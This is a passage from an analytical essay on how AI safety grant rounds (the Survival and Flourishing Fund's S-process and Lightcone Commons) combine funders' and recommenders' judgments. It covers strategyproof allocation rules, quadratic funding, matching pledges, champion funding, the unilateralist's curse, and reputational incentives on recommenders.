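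The best evidence on how much the evaluators' choices overlapped comes from one who directed $5.2 million and saw the first $11.2 million of their list funded. Other people's money must have covered about $6 million of that, leaving this evaluator's budget to cover about 46 percent. That share would have been 100 percent if nobody else had wanted any of those projects, and about 12 percent, the evaluator's share of the $45 million round, if all the evaluators had wanted exactly the same ones. Since this evaluator's list was unusual, a more typical evaluator with the same budget would probably have seen other people fund more of theirs. Overlap on this scale makes a splitting rule valuable, but it also gives evaluators more to gain by hiding their support for popular projects.

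Outsiders can check such figures only if participants publish them. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders choose whether to make their grants public, and evaluators may publish their orders, including how much of each recommendation the round filled.

Habryka plans a round every three months, with the next recommendations due around 23 January 2027, and hopes to move to monthly rounds after that. Decisions would then take two or three weeks on average. Shorter rounds would help applicants, but a funder would also lose less by skipping one to see what the others fund.

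### A rule that funders cannot manipulate

Some rules leave funders with nothing to gain from hiding their support, provided that the funders have preferences of a particular kind. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, studied donors who judge an outcome by whichever of their charities comes off worst. If *δ*(*x*) is the money that charity *x* receives and *v*(*x*) is the value the donor places on it, the donor's satisfaction is

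*u* = min [*δ*(*x*) / *v*(*x*)]

taken over all the charities the donor values. Economists call these *Leontief preferences*. A donor who values one charity at 2 and another at 1 wants the first to get twice as much as the second. Once the money stands at two to one, another dollar for only one of them is worth nothing to this donor.

Brandt and colleagues propose the distribution in which each donor gives their own money in the way that suits them best, given what the others give. They prove that exactly one such distribution always exists. In their first example, one donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C, while another has $100 and supports C and D. If each divides their money equally without knowing about the other, C gets $350 and D only $50. A central body that gave each charity $250 would spend $150 of the first donor's money on D, which that donor doesn't support. The proposed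 rule splits the first donor's money equally among A, B and C, at $300 each, and gives the second donor's $100 to D.

The rule is *group-strategyproof*, which means that no donor or group of donors can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two funders with $200,000 each care equally about a shared project and a favourite of their own, and each funder's satisfaction depends on whichever of their two projects gets less. The rule gives all three projects about $133,300. If one funder hides their support for the shared project, their favourite gets $200,000, and the other funder's money is split equally between the remaining two. The shared project then gets only $100,000, so the satisfaction of the funder who lied falls from about 133,300 to 100,000. The rule also gives donors a reason to contribute, since each is strictly better off putting in more money.

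The proposed rule can also help neglected causes. In another of the paper's examples, ten donors have $30 each. Every donor wants a charity for a common disease to get twice as much as a charity for a rare disease, and each donor favors a different rare disease. If they each split their money two to one without coordinating, the common disease gets $200 and each rare disease gets $10. Under the rule, each donor gives $5 to the common disease and $25 to their own rare one, so the common disease gets $50 and each rare disease gets $25, which is the ratio every donor wanted.

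Donors could reach this result without a platform. Brandt and colleagues show that if donors each spend a fixed sum every month, in whatever way looks best to them given what the charities have received so far, the overall shares converge to those the rule would have chosen. This requires only that charities publish the donations they receive. Quarterly rounds on Lightcone Commons somewhat resemble this process, but the proof covers donors with Leontief preferences, and the earlier example of A and B shows that funders with other preferences can keep shifting their donations in a cycle.

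Few funders of AI safety have such preferences. A funder who listed forty projects would have to consider a round worthless if one project got nothing, even if the other thirty-nine got everything they needed. Most funders want to reduce the total risk, and if two groups do similar research, more money for one can make up for less for the other. The assumption fits best when two kinds of work depend on each other. For example, developing a safety technique and persuading companies to use it each achieve little without the other. Even then, the funder would have to want to fund the two in a fixed ratio.

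The S-process makes nearly the opposite assumption. A recommender's curve for one project doesn't depend on what other projects receive, and the software adds up the good that each grant does. Brandt and colleagues report that when donors add up value this way, no rule can be strategyproof, always avoid outcomes that some donors could improve on without hurting any others, and always fund, for each donor, at least one charity that donor approves of. This holds even if donors only approve or disapprove of each charity and value every dollar to an approved charity equally. Valuing every dollar equally gives a curve that never falls, which is one of the curves funders might have, so a rule that covers all possible curves faces the same limit.

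### Giving up strategyproofness for a better result

The *Nash product rule* trades strategyproofness for better results. It multiplies the donors' satisfactions, giving more weight to donors who contribute more money, and chooses the distribution with the largest product. For donors with Leontief preferences, it chooses the same distribution as the rule of Brandt and colleagues. For donors who add up the good done, it can find compromises that Lightcone Commons would miss.

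Suppose two funders have $200,000 each. Both value every dollar given to a shared project at 8 units, and each values every dollar given to a private favourite at 10 and to the other's favourite at 0. On Lightcone Commons, honest funders would each rank their favourite first and spend everything on it, so the shared project would get nothing and each funder would get 2 million units of value. The Nash product rule gives all $400,000 to the shared project, and each funder gets 3.2 million units.

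But either funder can now gain by lying. If the first funder claims to value the shared project at only 2.5, the rule gives $133,300 to that funder's favourite and $266,700 to the shared project.

| | First funder gets | Second funder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds their own favourite | 2.00m | 2.00m |
| Nash product rule, both honest | 3.20m | 3.20m |
| Nash product rule, first funder lies | 3.47m | 2.13m |

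Even the honest funder does better in the last row than if the funders had each given separately. A rule that people can manipulate may therefore be better for everyone than one they can't. The Nash product rule also encourages donors to contribute their whole budget even when they have attractive uses for the money elsewhere, a result that Brandt and colleagues credit to earlier work by Florian Brandl and others. Lightcone Commons' split fails to do this in the example where A gives $1 million outside the platform. However, the Nash product rule sometimes behaves strangely. For instance, a charity can lose money because a donor has come to value it more. The rule also requires everyone to write down their values first, and a funder would find its results much harder to check than a two-to-one split.

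Funders could also use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the effect of their report on everyone else. It is strategyproof and picks the best outcome, but it collects money that it can't return to the participants or spend on the projects without weakening the incentive to report honestly. A philanthropist is unlikely to accept a mechanism that has to waste part of the donation.

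### Quadratic funding

*Quadratic funding* rewards projects that many people support. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018, and Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used it since 2019. A sponsor provides a pool of money and tops up each project's donations. If the donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

A project gets $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, with the sponsor paying $9,900 of that. If A gave $66,700 and B gave $83,300, the project would get about $299,000.

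The square roots correct for free-riding. If donor *i* gives another dollar, the project gains (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)/√*cᵢ* dollars. A selfish donor keeps giving until their own benefit from that gain falls to one dollar. At that point, the project's last dollar is worth √*cᵢ*/(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …) dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the donors' combined benefit from the last dollar is one dollar, which is the point at which a project should stop growing.

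The argument assumes that donors act separately, and the scheme breaks down quickly if they don't. Suppose two donors have $100,000 each and different favourite projects. If each supports their own, both projects get $100,000 and the sponsor pays nothing. If they agree to give $50,000 to each project, both projects get $200,000 and the sponsor pays $200,000, though neither donor cares about the other's favourite. One person can do the same thing with false identities, since $100 split among a hundred names counts as a hundred small donations. Checking identities helps against this but not against agreements between real donors, and in AI safety many of the donors know one another.

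Quadratic funding also assumes that donors count only the benefits to themselves, but donors to AI safety mostly care about the benefits to everyone. If two donors each count the full benefit to the world, the formula counts it twice and funds the project until the last dollar does only 50 cents' worth of good. With ten such donors, the last dollar does only 10 cents' worth. The scheme therefore suits a town choosing between a park and a library better than it suits a few large funders with similar aims.

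### Matching pledges

SFF's matching pledges address free-riding by smaller donors, who may reasonably think that SFF will fund a popular group whether or not they give. If SFF pays only when others give, their donations bring in SFF's money instead of replacing it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a more general version in 2004. Donors make offers that depend on how much others give and to which charities, and a computer determines which offers to carry out. Tallinn's condition for the first round of Lightcone Commons was a simple offer of this kind.

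A pledge encourages other donors to give only if they believe SFF will leave a group short when it fails to raise the outside money. If an excellent group does fail, SFF can either leave it short or cover the gap in the next round. Donors who expect SFF to cover the gap have no more reason to give than they had without the pledge.

Funders also have difficulty knowing how much of the outside money is new. Suppose a funder pledges to match donations dollar for dollar up to $100,000, and the group raises the full $100,000. If $50,000 would have come anyway and $30,000 came from donors who would otherwise have supported equally good groups, the pledge has added only $20,000 to the field's funding. Software that counted all the matched donations would calculate that each of the funder's dollars brought in another dollar instead of 20 cents.

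Lightcone Commons therefore has no special code for pledges. Applicants can mention them, and evaluators decide whether a pledge makes a grant more cost-effective, as they would with any other evidence. A commenter on the launch post who had received a pledge through SFF welcomed the change, because much matching does not bring in new money. The commenter added that it would be very odd if a grant from Coefficient Giving counted as a match for Moskovitz's money on Lightcone Commons, or if Tallinn's money in one process matched his money in the other. Habryka replied that the concept was a bit confusing and that few people would probably ask for such pledges. If someone did, he said, the platform could still release the money only in matching amounts.

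## One enthusiast or general agreement: how opinions should be combined

In the S-process, one recommender with enough money can fund a project that nobody else likes. This kind of rule is called *champion funding*, and SFF has deliberately used one since its first round in 2019. Alternatives include averaging the recommenders' ratings and holding a vote.

Even the critical post *SFF is very suboptimal* finds the basic idea of champion funding attractive, because people with different perspectives can each fund the projects they think are best. Champion funding also saves time, since not everyone has to study every application. Averaging ratings is awkward when people have only a few minutes per application. If a skipped application counts as a zero, a project that one person studied and five skipped will get a low average however good it is.

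### What each rule gets wrong

Suppose six recommenders rate projects on a scale where 1 is the value of the best other use of the money, so the funder wants to support anything worth more than 1. One project is worthless, with a true value of 0. Each recommender's rating of it is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the others' errors. Any one of them then has a 16 percent chance of rating it above 1. The chance that at least one does is

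1 − 0.841⁶ ≈ 65 percent

The error in their average rating is smaller by a factor of √6, so its standard deviation is about 0.41. The average therefore exceeds 1 only about 0.7 percent of the time.

Averaging rarely rejects a good project when every expert can see that it is good. If the true value is 2, the average exceeds 1 more than 99 percent of the time. But if one expert sees a value of 3 and the other five see 0, the average is 0.5 and the project is not funded.

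| What a project needs | Chance of funding if worthless | Chance of funding if worth 2 | One expert sees 3, five others see 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating above 1 | 65% | Over 99% | Funded |
| Two ratings above 1 | 24% | Over 99% | Rejected |
| Four ratings above 1 | 0.7% | 95% | Rejected |
| Average above 1 | 0.7% | 99% | Rejected |

Funding the worthless project wastes 1 unit of value, and missing the expert's project loses 2 if the expert is right. Champion funding then beats averaging only if there is at least one such valuable project for about every three worthless ones, which seems like a high proportion.

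A higher bar makes champion funding look much better. If a champion has to rate a project above 2, the chance of funding a worthless one falls to 13 percent, and one hidden gem for every sixteen worthless projects is enough. A tight budget raises the bar because recommenders can fund only their favourites. Champion funding was therefore most error-prone in the 2021 round, when money was plentiful. But for champion funding to be as strict as averaging with worthless projects, the bar would have to be slightly above 3, and the expert's project would just miss it.

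Whether the funder should follow the expert depends on how much the other five recommenders know. Suppose the true values of projects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If all six recommenders are equally accurate, with the same errors as before, the best estimate of the project's value is 3/7, or 0.43, and the funder should reject it. If the expert's typical error is only 0.5 and the others' is 3, the best estimate is about 2.2, and the funder should support it. Weighting each opinion by its accuracy would work better than either champion funding or a plain average, but the funder would have to know who understands which project. In the S-process, the funder uses curves to express trust in each recommender overall, not subject by subject, so any adjustment for expertise in a particular subject has to come from discussion or from the funder's changes to individual grants.

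All this assumes that disagreement comes from errors of judgment. If recommenders disagree because they want different things, averaging their ratings produces a compromise rather than a better estimate. A funder who is unsure whose aims are right may prefer to divide the money among people with different aims and let each group spend its share in its own way.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hedges by allocating some of the money through a simulated "mean recommender", which uses the average of all the recommenders' curves. It directed 9 percent of the recommended money in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. In 2025, it allocated money to 31 of the 88 recommended projects, and the other 57 depended entirely on individual recommenders. Some of those 57 may still have been popular, since the mean recommender gives less to projects that others have already funded.

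### The winner's curse

People who win auctions often pay too much. If many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders think the winner has overpaid.

A champion is in a similar position. With six recommenders and the errors assumed above, the most enthusiastic one overestimates a project by 1.27 on average. With twelve, the number SFF has used since 2024, the average overestimate is 1.63. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) contrasts this with a well-known result about juries. A group's average estimate tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, while its highest estimate gets further away.

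Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a funder who picks the best-rated projects from a long list tends to pick ones that were overrated. If 200 applications were equally good and six recommenders rated each, the one with the highest average rating would look about 1.1 better than it was, and the one with the highest single rating about 3.3 better. Grants will therefore tend to disappoint funders somewhat even when every recommender is honest and unbiased.

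To avoid overpaying, sensible bidders ask what the item is probably worth if theirs turns out to be the highest bid, and they bid less than their own estimate. A recommender can likewise ask how good a project is likely to be if nobody else wants to fund it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when any one of them can go ahead alone. In their example, true values and estimation errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. By the same calculation, it is about 1.2 for each of six.

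S-process recommenders can read one another's notes and talk, so they don't have to guess what the others think. A recommender who finds that five colleagues have studied a project and dislike it can lower their own rating. But recommenders may also copy each other, and if five people adopt a sixth person's impression, their agreement adds no evidence. Mowshowitz thought that first impressions and previous funding decisions had a large influence in 2021.

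Independent agreement is much stronger evidence than one recommender's enthusiasm, but champion funding makes little use of it. Under the earlier assumptions, if the only recommender to look at a project rates it at 2, the best estimate of its value is 1. If three recommenders independently rate it at 2, the best estimate is 1.5. Mowshowitz complained that the S-process treats these two cases too similarly. If three people each think that a group could use $1 million and no more, the group gets about as much as if only one of them thought so.

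A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* proposes that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", each forming their own view without pressure to agree, then combining them when making an important decision. For a grant round, this suggests recording everyone's ratings before any discussion. SFF could use the recommenders' initial curves for this.

### When a grant could do harm

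Some grants could make things worse rather than just waste money. A project might speed up the development of dangerous AI, or run a campaign so badly that politicians stop listening to anyone else on the subject. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a harmful action alone, it is more likely to happen, which Bostrom and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

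This can happen even when everyone is unselfish and unbiased. Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each recommender will fund anything they rate above 0. With the same random errors as before, the chance that at least one of six recommenders funds it is again 65 percent, and with twelve it is 87 percent.

A veto creates the same problem in reverse. If a project is worth +1 and any of six people can block it by rating it below 0, the chance that somebody does is also 65 percent. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote, in a reply to the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, that any member could veto any grant recommendation. This protects a fund from a colleague's bad idea or undisclosed tie, but it is a serious drawback for a fund that wants to support unusual projects.

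Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can demand a higher estimate before acting, as in the calculation above, or keep their own opinion but let the group decide. In a simulated group of five, a majority vote did nearly as well as knowing the truth. Even a rule that the tallest person decides greatly reduced the losses, since a bad project then goes ahead only if that one person overestimates it. In the six-person example, this rule would cut the chance of funding the harmful project from 65 to 16 percent. But it would also ignore everyone else's opinion, even if one of them were an expert.

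*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on people acting naively on their own impressions. Someone who likes an idea should notice that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, which suggests that the others dislike it. If everyone reasons this way, they do best to act only some of the time. Suppose fifteen people have impressions that are right 75 percent of the time, good and bad ideas are equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. Each person with a favourable impression then goes ahead with a probability of about 15 percent. The group still carries out about 43 percent of the bad ideas, compared with almost 99 percent if everyone is naive, and it misses 18 percent of the good ones. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so people do much better by sharing their impressions than by reasoning carefully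 on their own.

History gives some support to people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a further norm against acting alone would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks may have done more good than harm, but suggest we may remember their successes better than their failures. They also think the pressure to conform has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality.

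Another commenter on the same post points out that everyone in the model is trying to serve the common good. Tubman's opponents were not, so we can learn little from her case about how colleagues with shared aims should settle a disagreement. SFF's recommenders fall in between, since they broadly share the goal of avoiding catastrophe but have different outlooks.

Champion funding therefore seems easiest to defend for projects whose worst outcome is that they achieve nothing. For projects that could do serious damage, a second supporter or a careful attempt to answer objections is worth some delay. However, recommenders may also disagree about which projects are dangerous.

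### How SFF handles objections

Early S-process rounds gave recommenders a weak veto. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), any recommender could stop the group from officially endorsing a grant. The funder could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the published list.

Recommenders repeatedly voted to give it up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) records a unanimous decision to remove it. It was back in the next two rounds, according to the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the second half of 2021, Mowshowitz's group also gave it up unanimously.

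Mowshowitz explained that a recommender who had a veto and didn't use it would seem to endorse every grant on the list. He would have felt obliged to veto one organisation, and two others that narrowly missed funding if they had received it. Without the veto, SFF could publish everything and no recommender had to answer for grants they disliked.

By the first half of 2022, public disendorsements had replaced the veto. In that round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund marked one grant as disendorsed, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center. It marked none in the second half of 2023, one in 2024 and two in 2025, including $30,000 to the company Zig Zag Technology. Public objections are rare, but recommenders may keep many others private, especially in a small field where they may need the applicant's goodwill later.

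A disendorsement warns other donors, but doesn't seem to stop an organisation from being recommended again. The Earth Law Center, for example, received another recommendation, for $24,000, in the second half of 2023. How an organisation is received also depends on who the recommenders are. The Charter Cities Institute appeared on the published lists for 2019, the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, when a single objection would have kept it off. In 2024, at least two of the twelve recommenders disendorsed it.

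Persuasion probably prevents more grants than any formal rule. In 2021, some recommenders considered funding several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of these received nothing. Mowshowitz also believes the group would have used an ultimatum as a last resort against one organisation, and possibly one or two more, but he doubts whether it would have worked.

This willingness to listen also has a drawback. Mowshowitz describes a common attitude that the group might as well fund a cheap project, since it was unlikely to do harm even if it might not do much good. The group was much more reluctant to fund ambitious projects with an obvious risk. Champion funding is meant to let bold ideas get funded despite a cautious committee, but it can't do so if each potential champion is cautious as well.

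### Counting opposition

In 2021, a recommender who thought a project terrible would enter zero on their curve, the same as one who thought it useless. Mowshowitz therefore proposed letting recommenders enter negative values, which everyone would see. Others could then decide how far to adjust their own ratings, and would distinguish between being persuaded by an argument and merely deferring to a colleague.

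The proposal would help most when only one person knows about a danger. Suppose five recommenders rate a project at 2, and a sixth has learned that it would do great harm and rates it at −20. Champion funding and majority voting would both fund it. Averaging would also fund it if ratings below zero were counted as zero, because the average would be 1.67, above the bar of 1. If negative ratings were counted in full, the average would be −1.67 and the project would be rejected.

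In the 2025 results, the synthetic mean recommender gave Ovelle Bio $108,000 despite the disendorsements it received. If the curves still could not go below zero, the strength of the opposition did not affect the amount.

But if the software averaged negative values automatically, every recommender would in effect have a veto. In the example, the sixth recommender could stop the project by claiming any value below −4, whether or not they believed it. Capping the values would limit this abuse but also weaken sincere warnings. Mowshowitz found that all the mathematical solutions he looked at created terrible incentives. He thought the deeper problem was that one recommender's numbers have no clear relation to another's. Rescaling everyone's curves, as SFF now does for its mean recommender, doesn't solve this. His own version, which lets each recommender decide how to respond, is safer because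 a false alarm has no effect unless another recommender believes it.

Mowshowitz proposes funding projects with majority support first, then dividing the rest of the money among the recommenders. This would combine general agreement with champion funding, but a champion could still fund something harmful with the remaining money. It would also favour famous organisations, since a project can't win a majority if most recommenders never read its application. With a larger budget, a majority would fund more projects, so in a year like 2026 the first stage might leave champions with much less to spend.

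### Evidence from science funding

Public research agencies have faced the same choice for decades. They have more experience with it than SFF does, but most of that experience concerns how reviewers judge proposals rather than what the research achieved.

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In it, 43 reviewers rated and wrote critiques of 25 real cancer research proposals, with several reviewers assessing each. Two ratings of the same proposal were no more alike, on average, than ratings of two different proposals. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

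This result would weaken the case for every rule if it held for applications in general. Averaging reduces random error only if the ratings contain some information about quality, and an enthusiastic champion might just score generously. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25 proposals, so the experiment tested whether reviewers could rank good proposals, not whether they could tell good from bad. Elena Erosheva and colleagues later showed that agreement can appear to be zero in such a narrow range even when reviewers agree reasonably well across all applications.

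The result probably applies to the later stages of an S-process round, when recommenders have rejected most of the applications and are comparing the rest. It is weaker evidence about the first pass. Recommenders spend less time on most proposals than NIH reviewers do, and AI safety has fewer settled standards, so there is no reason to expect them to agree more than NIH reviewers. The S-process also avoids part of the scoring problem, since a recommender who is generous to every applicant gets no extra money to direct.

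The closest parallel to champion funding comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that supports risky energy technology. Outside experts review its proposals, but programme directors can override their scores. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records and found that directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially those that at least one reviewer rated highly. The agency therefore funded more uncertain and more creative ideas than it would have by following the average score.

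This shows that individual discretion can change what gets funded in the way SFF hopes, but not that the unusual choices turned out better. ARPA-E's directors also work full-time, know their subject, manage the projects they choose and can end failing ones. An S-process recommender works part-time and may have no role after the round, so a mistaken enthusiasm is harder to correct.

Some science funders instead limit how many projects a single enthusiast can get funded. They give each reviewer a *golden ticket*, which guarantees a grant for one proposal whatever the others think. Six reviewers can then save at most six projects from rejection, and each has to choose the one they believe in most. SFF could copy this by allocating most of the budget by general agreement and reserving a fixed sum for each recommender's favourite. At present it does roughly the opposite, allocating about a tenth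 of the money according to the average.

Other funders use *partial lotteries*. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among those the reviewers cannot reliably rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory research grants this way since 2013, and the British Academy has used the method for small grants since 2022. In a survey of the New Zealand applicants, 63 percent found the lottery acceptable for those grants. When announcing its grants for the first half of 2020, SFF warned that it might also have used some randomisation to choose between borderline grants that did not all fit the budget. A lottery saves the time that recommenders would spend on distinctions they can't make, but it would ignore what a lone expert knows, and it is safe only if the first stage removes harmful projects.

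In *distributed peer review*, applicants assess one another's proposals. The US National Science Foundation tried this in 2013 with a group of engineering applicants, who each reviewed seven other proposals. To discourage applicants from marking down their rivals, it slightly improved the chances of those whose rankings were close to everyone else's. If each of SFF's 200 applicants reviewed seven proposals, they would produce 1,400 reviews, far more than a dozen recommenders could manage. But as with peer prediction, rewarding agreement would discourage a lone expert from reporting a value of 3. Many AI safety applicants are also one another's friends, former colleagues or direct competitors, and few could judge both a mathematical research agenda and a lobbying campaign.

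## What recommenders are rewarded for: reputation, pay and legibility

Funders of AI safety rarely learn whether a recommender was right, so they can seldom reward accuracy directly. Instead, they invite back the recommenders they trust and give them more money to direct. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes the S-process as one in which several recommenders "compete to convince the funders". A recommender who wants influence therefore has to persuade funders that their judgment is good, which can require different behaviour from judging well.

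### Protecting a reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, 1990) explains why managers who want to look skilled may copy one another. In its model, nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are skilled. Skilled managers tend to reach the same conclusions because they respond to the same real evidence, while the others respond to noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of skill, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague looks less skilled.

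Suppose two recommenders judge a project in turn. Each has an even chance of being able, and the project has an even chance of being good. Able recommenders all form the same impression, which is right 80 percent of the time. The others' impressions are coin flips. A funder who expects honest reports and later sees how the project went will estimate the second recommender's chance of being able as follows.

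| | Second recommender was right | Second recommender was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the first** | 65% | 46% |
| **Disagreed with the first** | 53% | 13% |

If a second recommender's impression contradicts the first one's report, they should think the project equally likely to be good or bad. Agreeing with the report then gives them an average reputation of 56 percent, compared with 33 percent for disagreeing. They therefore do better by copying the first report, which leaves the funder with two reports based on one opinion.

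In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied an adviser who has no stake in the project and only wants to seem well informed. They found that such an adviser generally can't be trusted to report everything they know, so the funder can learn only roughly what the adviser thinks, much as with the biased recommender in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Even a recommender who knows they are able may hide a correct minority view to protect their reputation. Suppose most people think poorly of a research agenda, and only 20 percent of its projects turn out well. An able recommender's impression of a project is right 90 percent of the time, and a poor recommender's is right 50 percent of the time. The funder thinks the two types are equally common. An able recommender with a favourable impression should put the project's chance of success at 69 percent. But able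 recommenders form favourable impressions of only 26 percent of these projects, compared with 50 percent for poor ones. A favourable report therefore lowers the funder's estimate of the chance that the recommender is able from 50 to 34 percent, while an unfavourable report would raise it to 60 percent.

Following up on grants doesn't solve the problem, because a project that nobody funds leaves no result to check. If the recommender calls the project weak and it gets no money, their reputation stays at 60 percent. If they recommend it and it is funded, their reputation rises to 64 percent if the project succeeds and falls to 17 percent if it fails. With a 69 percent chance of success, their reputation after recommending it averages about 50 percent. They are therefore better off calling the project weak, even if the funder checks every grant carefully.

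Their silence hurts the funder. If a success is worth three times as much as a failed grant wastes, acting on every honest favourable report would gain the funder an average of 0.18 per project reviewed, counting a wasted grant as a loss of 1. The funder would not need to know which recommenders are able. Without honest reports, the funder rejects all the projects and gains nothing.

The calculation leaves out any wish to see a good project funded, which is presumably why most recommenders take part. Competition can also reward people for standing out. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their differences, because a correct forecast is worth more when few others made it. Suppose a funder will give extra money next year to one person, chosen at random from those who backed this year's most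 successful project. If five recommenders back a project with a 30 percent chance of being the most successful, a sixth who joins them has a 5 percent chance of getting the money. The sixth would have a 10 percent chance as the only backer of a project with a 10 percent chance of success.

Recommenders may therefore copy each other or differ for the sake of it, depending on how funders choose whom to trust. The Lightcone Commons evaluator's unusual list attracted about $5 million, which suggests that at least some funders reward difference. A funder who wants to avoid encouraging either behavior has to judge the reasoning behind a list, which takes much more time than seeing how much it differs from the others.

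### Telling funders what they already think

A recommender can also try to agree with the funder. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a manager who can't observe the truth and so judges a subordinate's report by comparing it with the manager's own impression. This gives the subordinate a reason to investigate carefully, since doing so usually brings them closer to what the manager found. But a subordinate who also has some idea of what the manager thinks will shade the report towards it.

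Suppose a recommender's research suggests that a project deserves $300,000, but they have heard that the funder has about $100,000 in mind. If they know the funder's view exactly and want only to match it, they will recommend $100,000. If they know it less precisely, they might recommend $200,000. The funder then takes the recommendation as independent support for a small grant, although it partly reflects the funder's own opinion. Prendergast found that employers may do better to weaken incentives to match their views, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

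Tallinn, SFF's main funder, publishes his priorities, and in 2021 he made himself available for questions, so recommenders have plenty of information about what he thinks. Mowshowitz wrote after that round that recommenders had to weigh their own view of where the money should go against what Tallinn and the other funders would think. The funders seemed to want both the recommenders' own judgement and decisions that served the funders' values. Adopting a funder's values is part of the job, but recommenders who also adopt the funder's factual beliefs tell the funder nothing new.

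Lightcone Commons tells evaluators that discussion helps funders see "how closely your priorities match theirs". This helps donors find someone with similar aims, but priorities also reflect beliefs, so a donor who delegates to whoever agrees with them may be choosing someone with the same blind spots. Tallinn's habit of choosing recommenders with different outlooks guards against this, but the funder must be willing to pay for projects they might have rejected themselves.

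Whole organisations can face the same pressure. EA Funds planned to separate its leadership from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), partly to make people more willing to disagree with the larger funder. The chairs of two EA Funds programmes were to step down, and EA Funds expected to rarely let anyone chair a fund while working for Open Philanthropy.

### Names, rotation and open records

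Only three of the six recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose to be named in 2021: Mowshowitz, Habryka and Beth Barnes. In its round for the second half of 2023, SFF again named only those of its six recommenders who agreed. The funder knows who the anonymous recommenders are, so they still have every reason to please it, but they have less reason to worry about offending applicants. That matters because a rejected applicant may later be a potential employer. However, outsiders can't check anonymous recommenders' ties to the groups that received money.

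Being known to direct money can also distort the information a recommender receives. Mowshowitz worries that Lightcone Commons could damage his and other evaluators' "epistemic environment", presumably because people who want grants will talk to them differently. He reports that SFF did not have this effect, which has made him less worried. He thinks people trust him with such decisions because he spends his time trying to understand things and explain them, and that he would lose that ability if he devoted himself to steering as much money as possible.

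Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can use a pseudonym that stays the same from round to round, so funders can follow their judgement without knowing their names. However, evaluators can join only if a funder brings them in or Habryka selects them, and he is less likely to select people who want to hide their identity. New funders are also less likely to give money to pseudonymous evaluators, whose other writing they can't look up. A pseudonym is therefore most useful to someone a funder already trusts.

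Choosing recommenders partly at random, as Tallinn did in 2021, makes another invitation depend less on how they behaved last time. This weakens their incentive to please him, but also their incentive to do careful work. Evaluators who stay on Lightcone Commons from round to round have more to lose if they misbehave, but also more reason to stand by old mistakes. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Lars Stole, 1996) models managers who want to be known as quick learners. New managers overreact to new information to show that they have learned something, while established managers react too little because changing course suggests that they were wrong before. An evaluator who keeps a standing list of priorities and updates it every quarter is in the established manager's position.

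Open records make it easier to catch careless or dishonest recommenders. But Andrea Prat argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that, while it helps to see the results of an expert's decisions, seeing the decisions themselves can lead the expert to do whatever an able person would be expected to do and ignore private evidence to the contrary. Funders on Lightcone Commons can read evaluators' lists and watch their debates immediately, while the results of most grants take years to appear.

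The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence about open records. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) found that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared better, and that the better preparation seemed to outweigh the conformity. Central bankers face much closer public scrutiny than evaluators do, but a newcomer on Lightcone Commons might well react the same way.

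### A fee on the money directed

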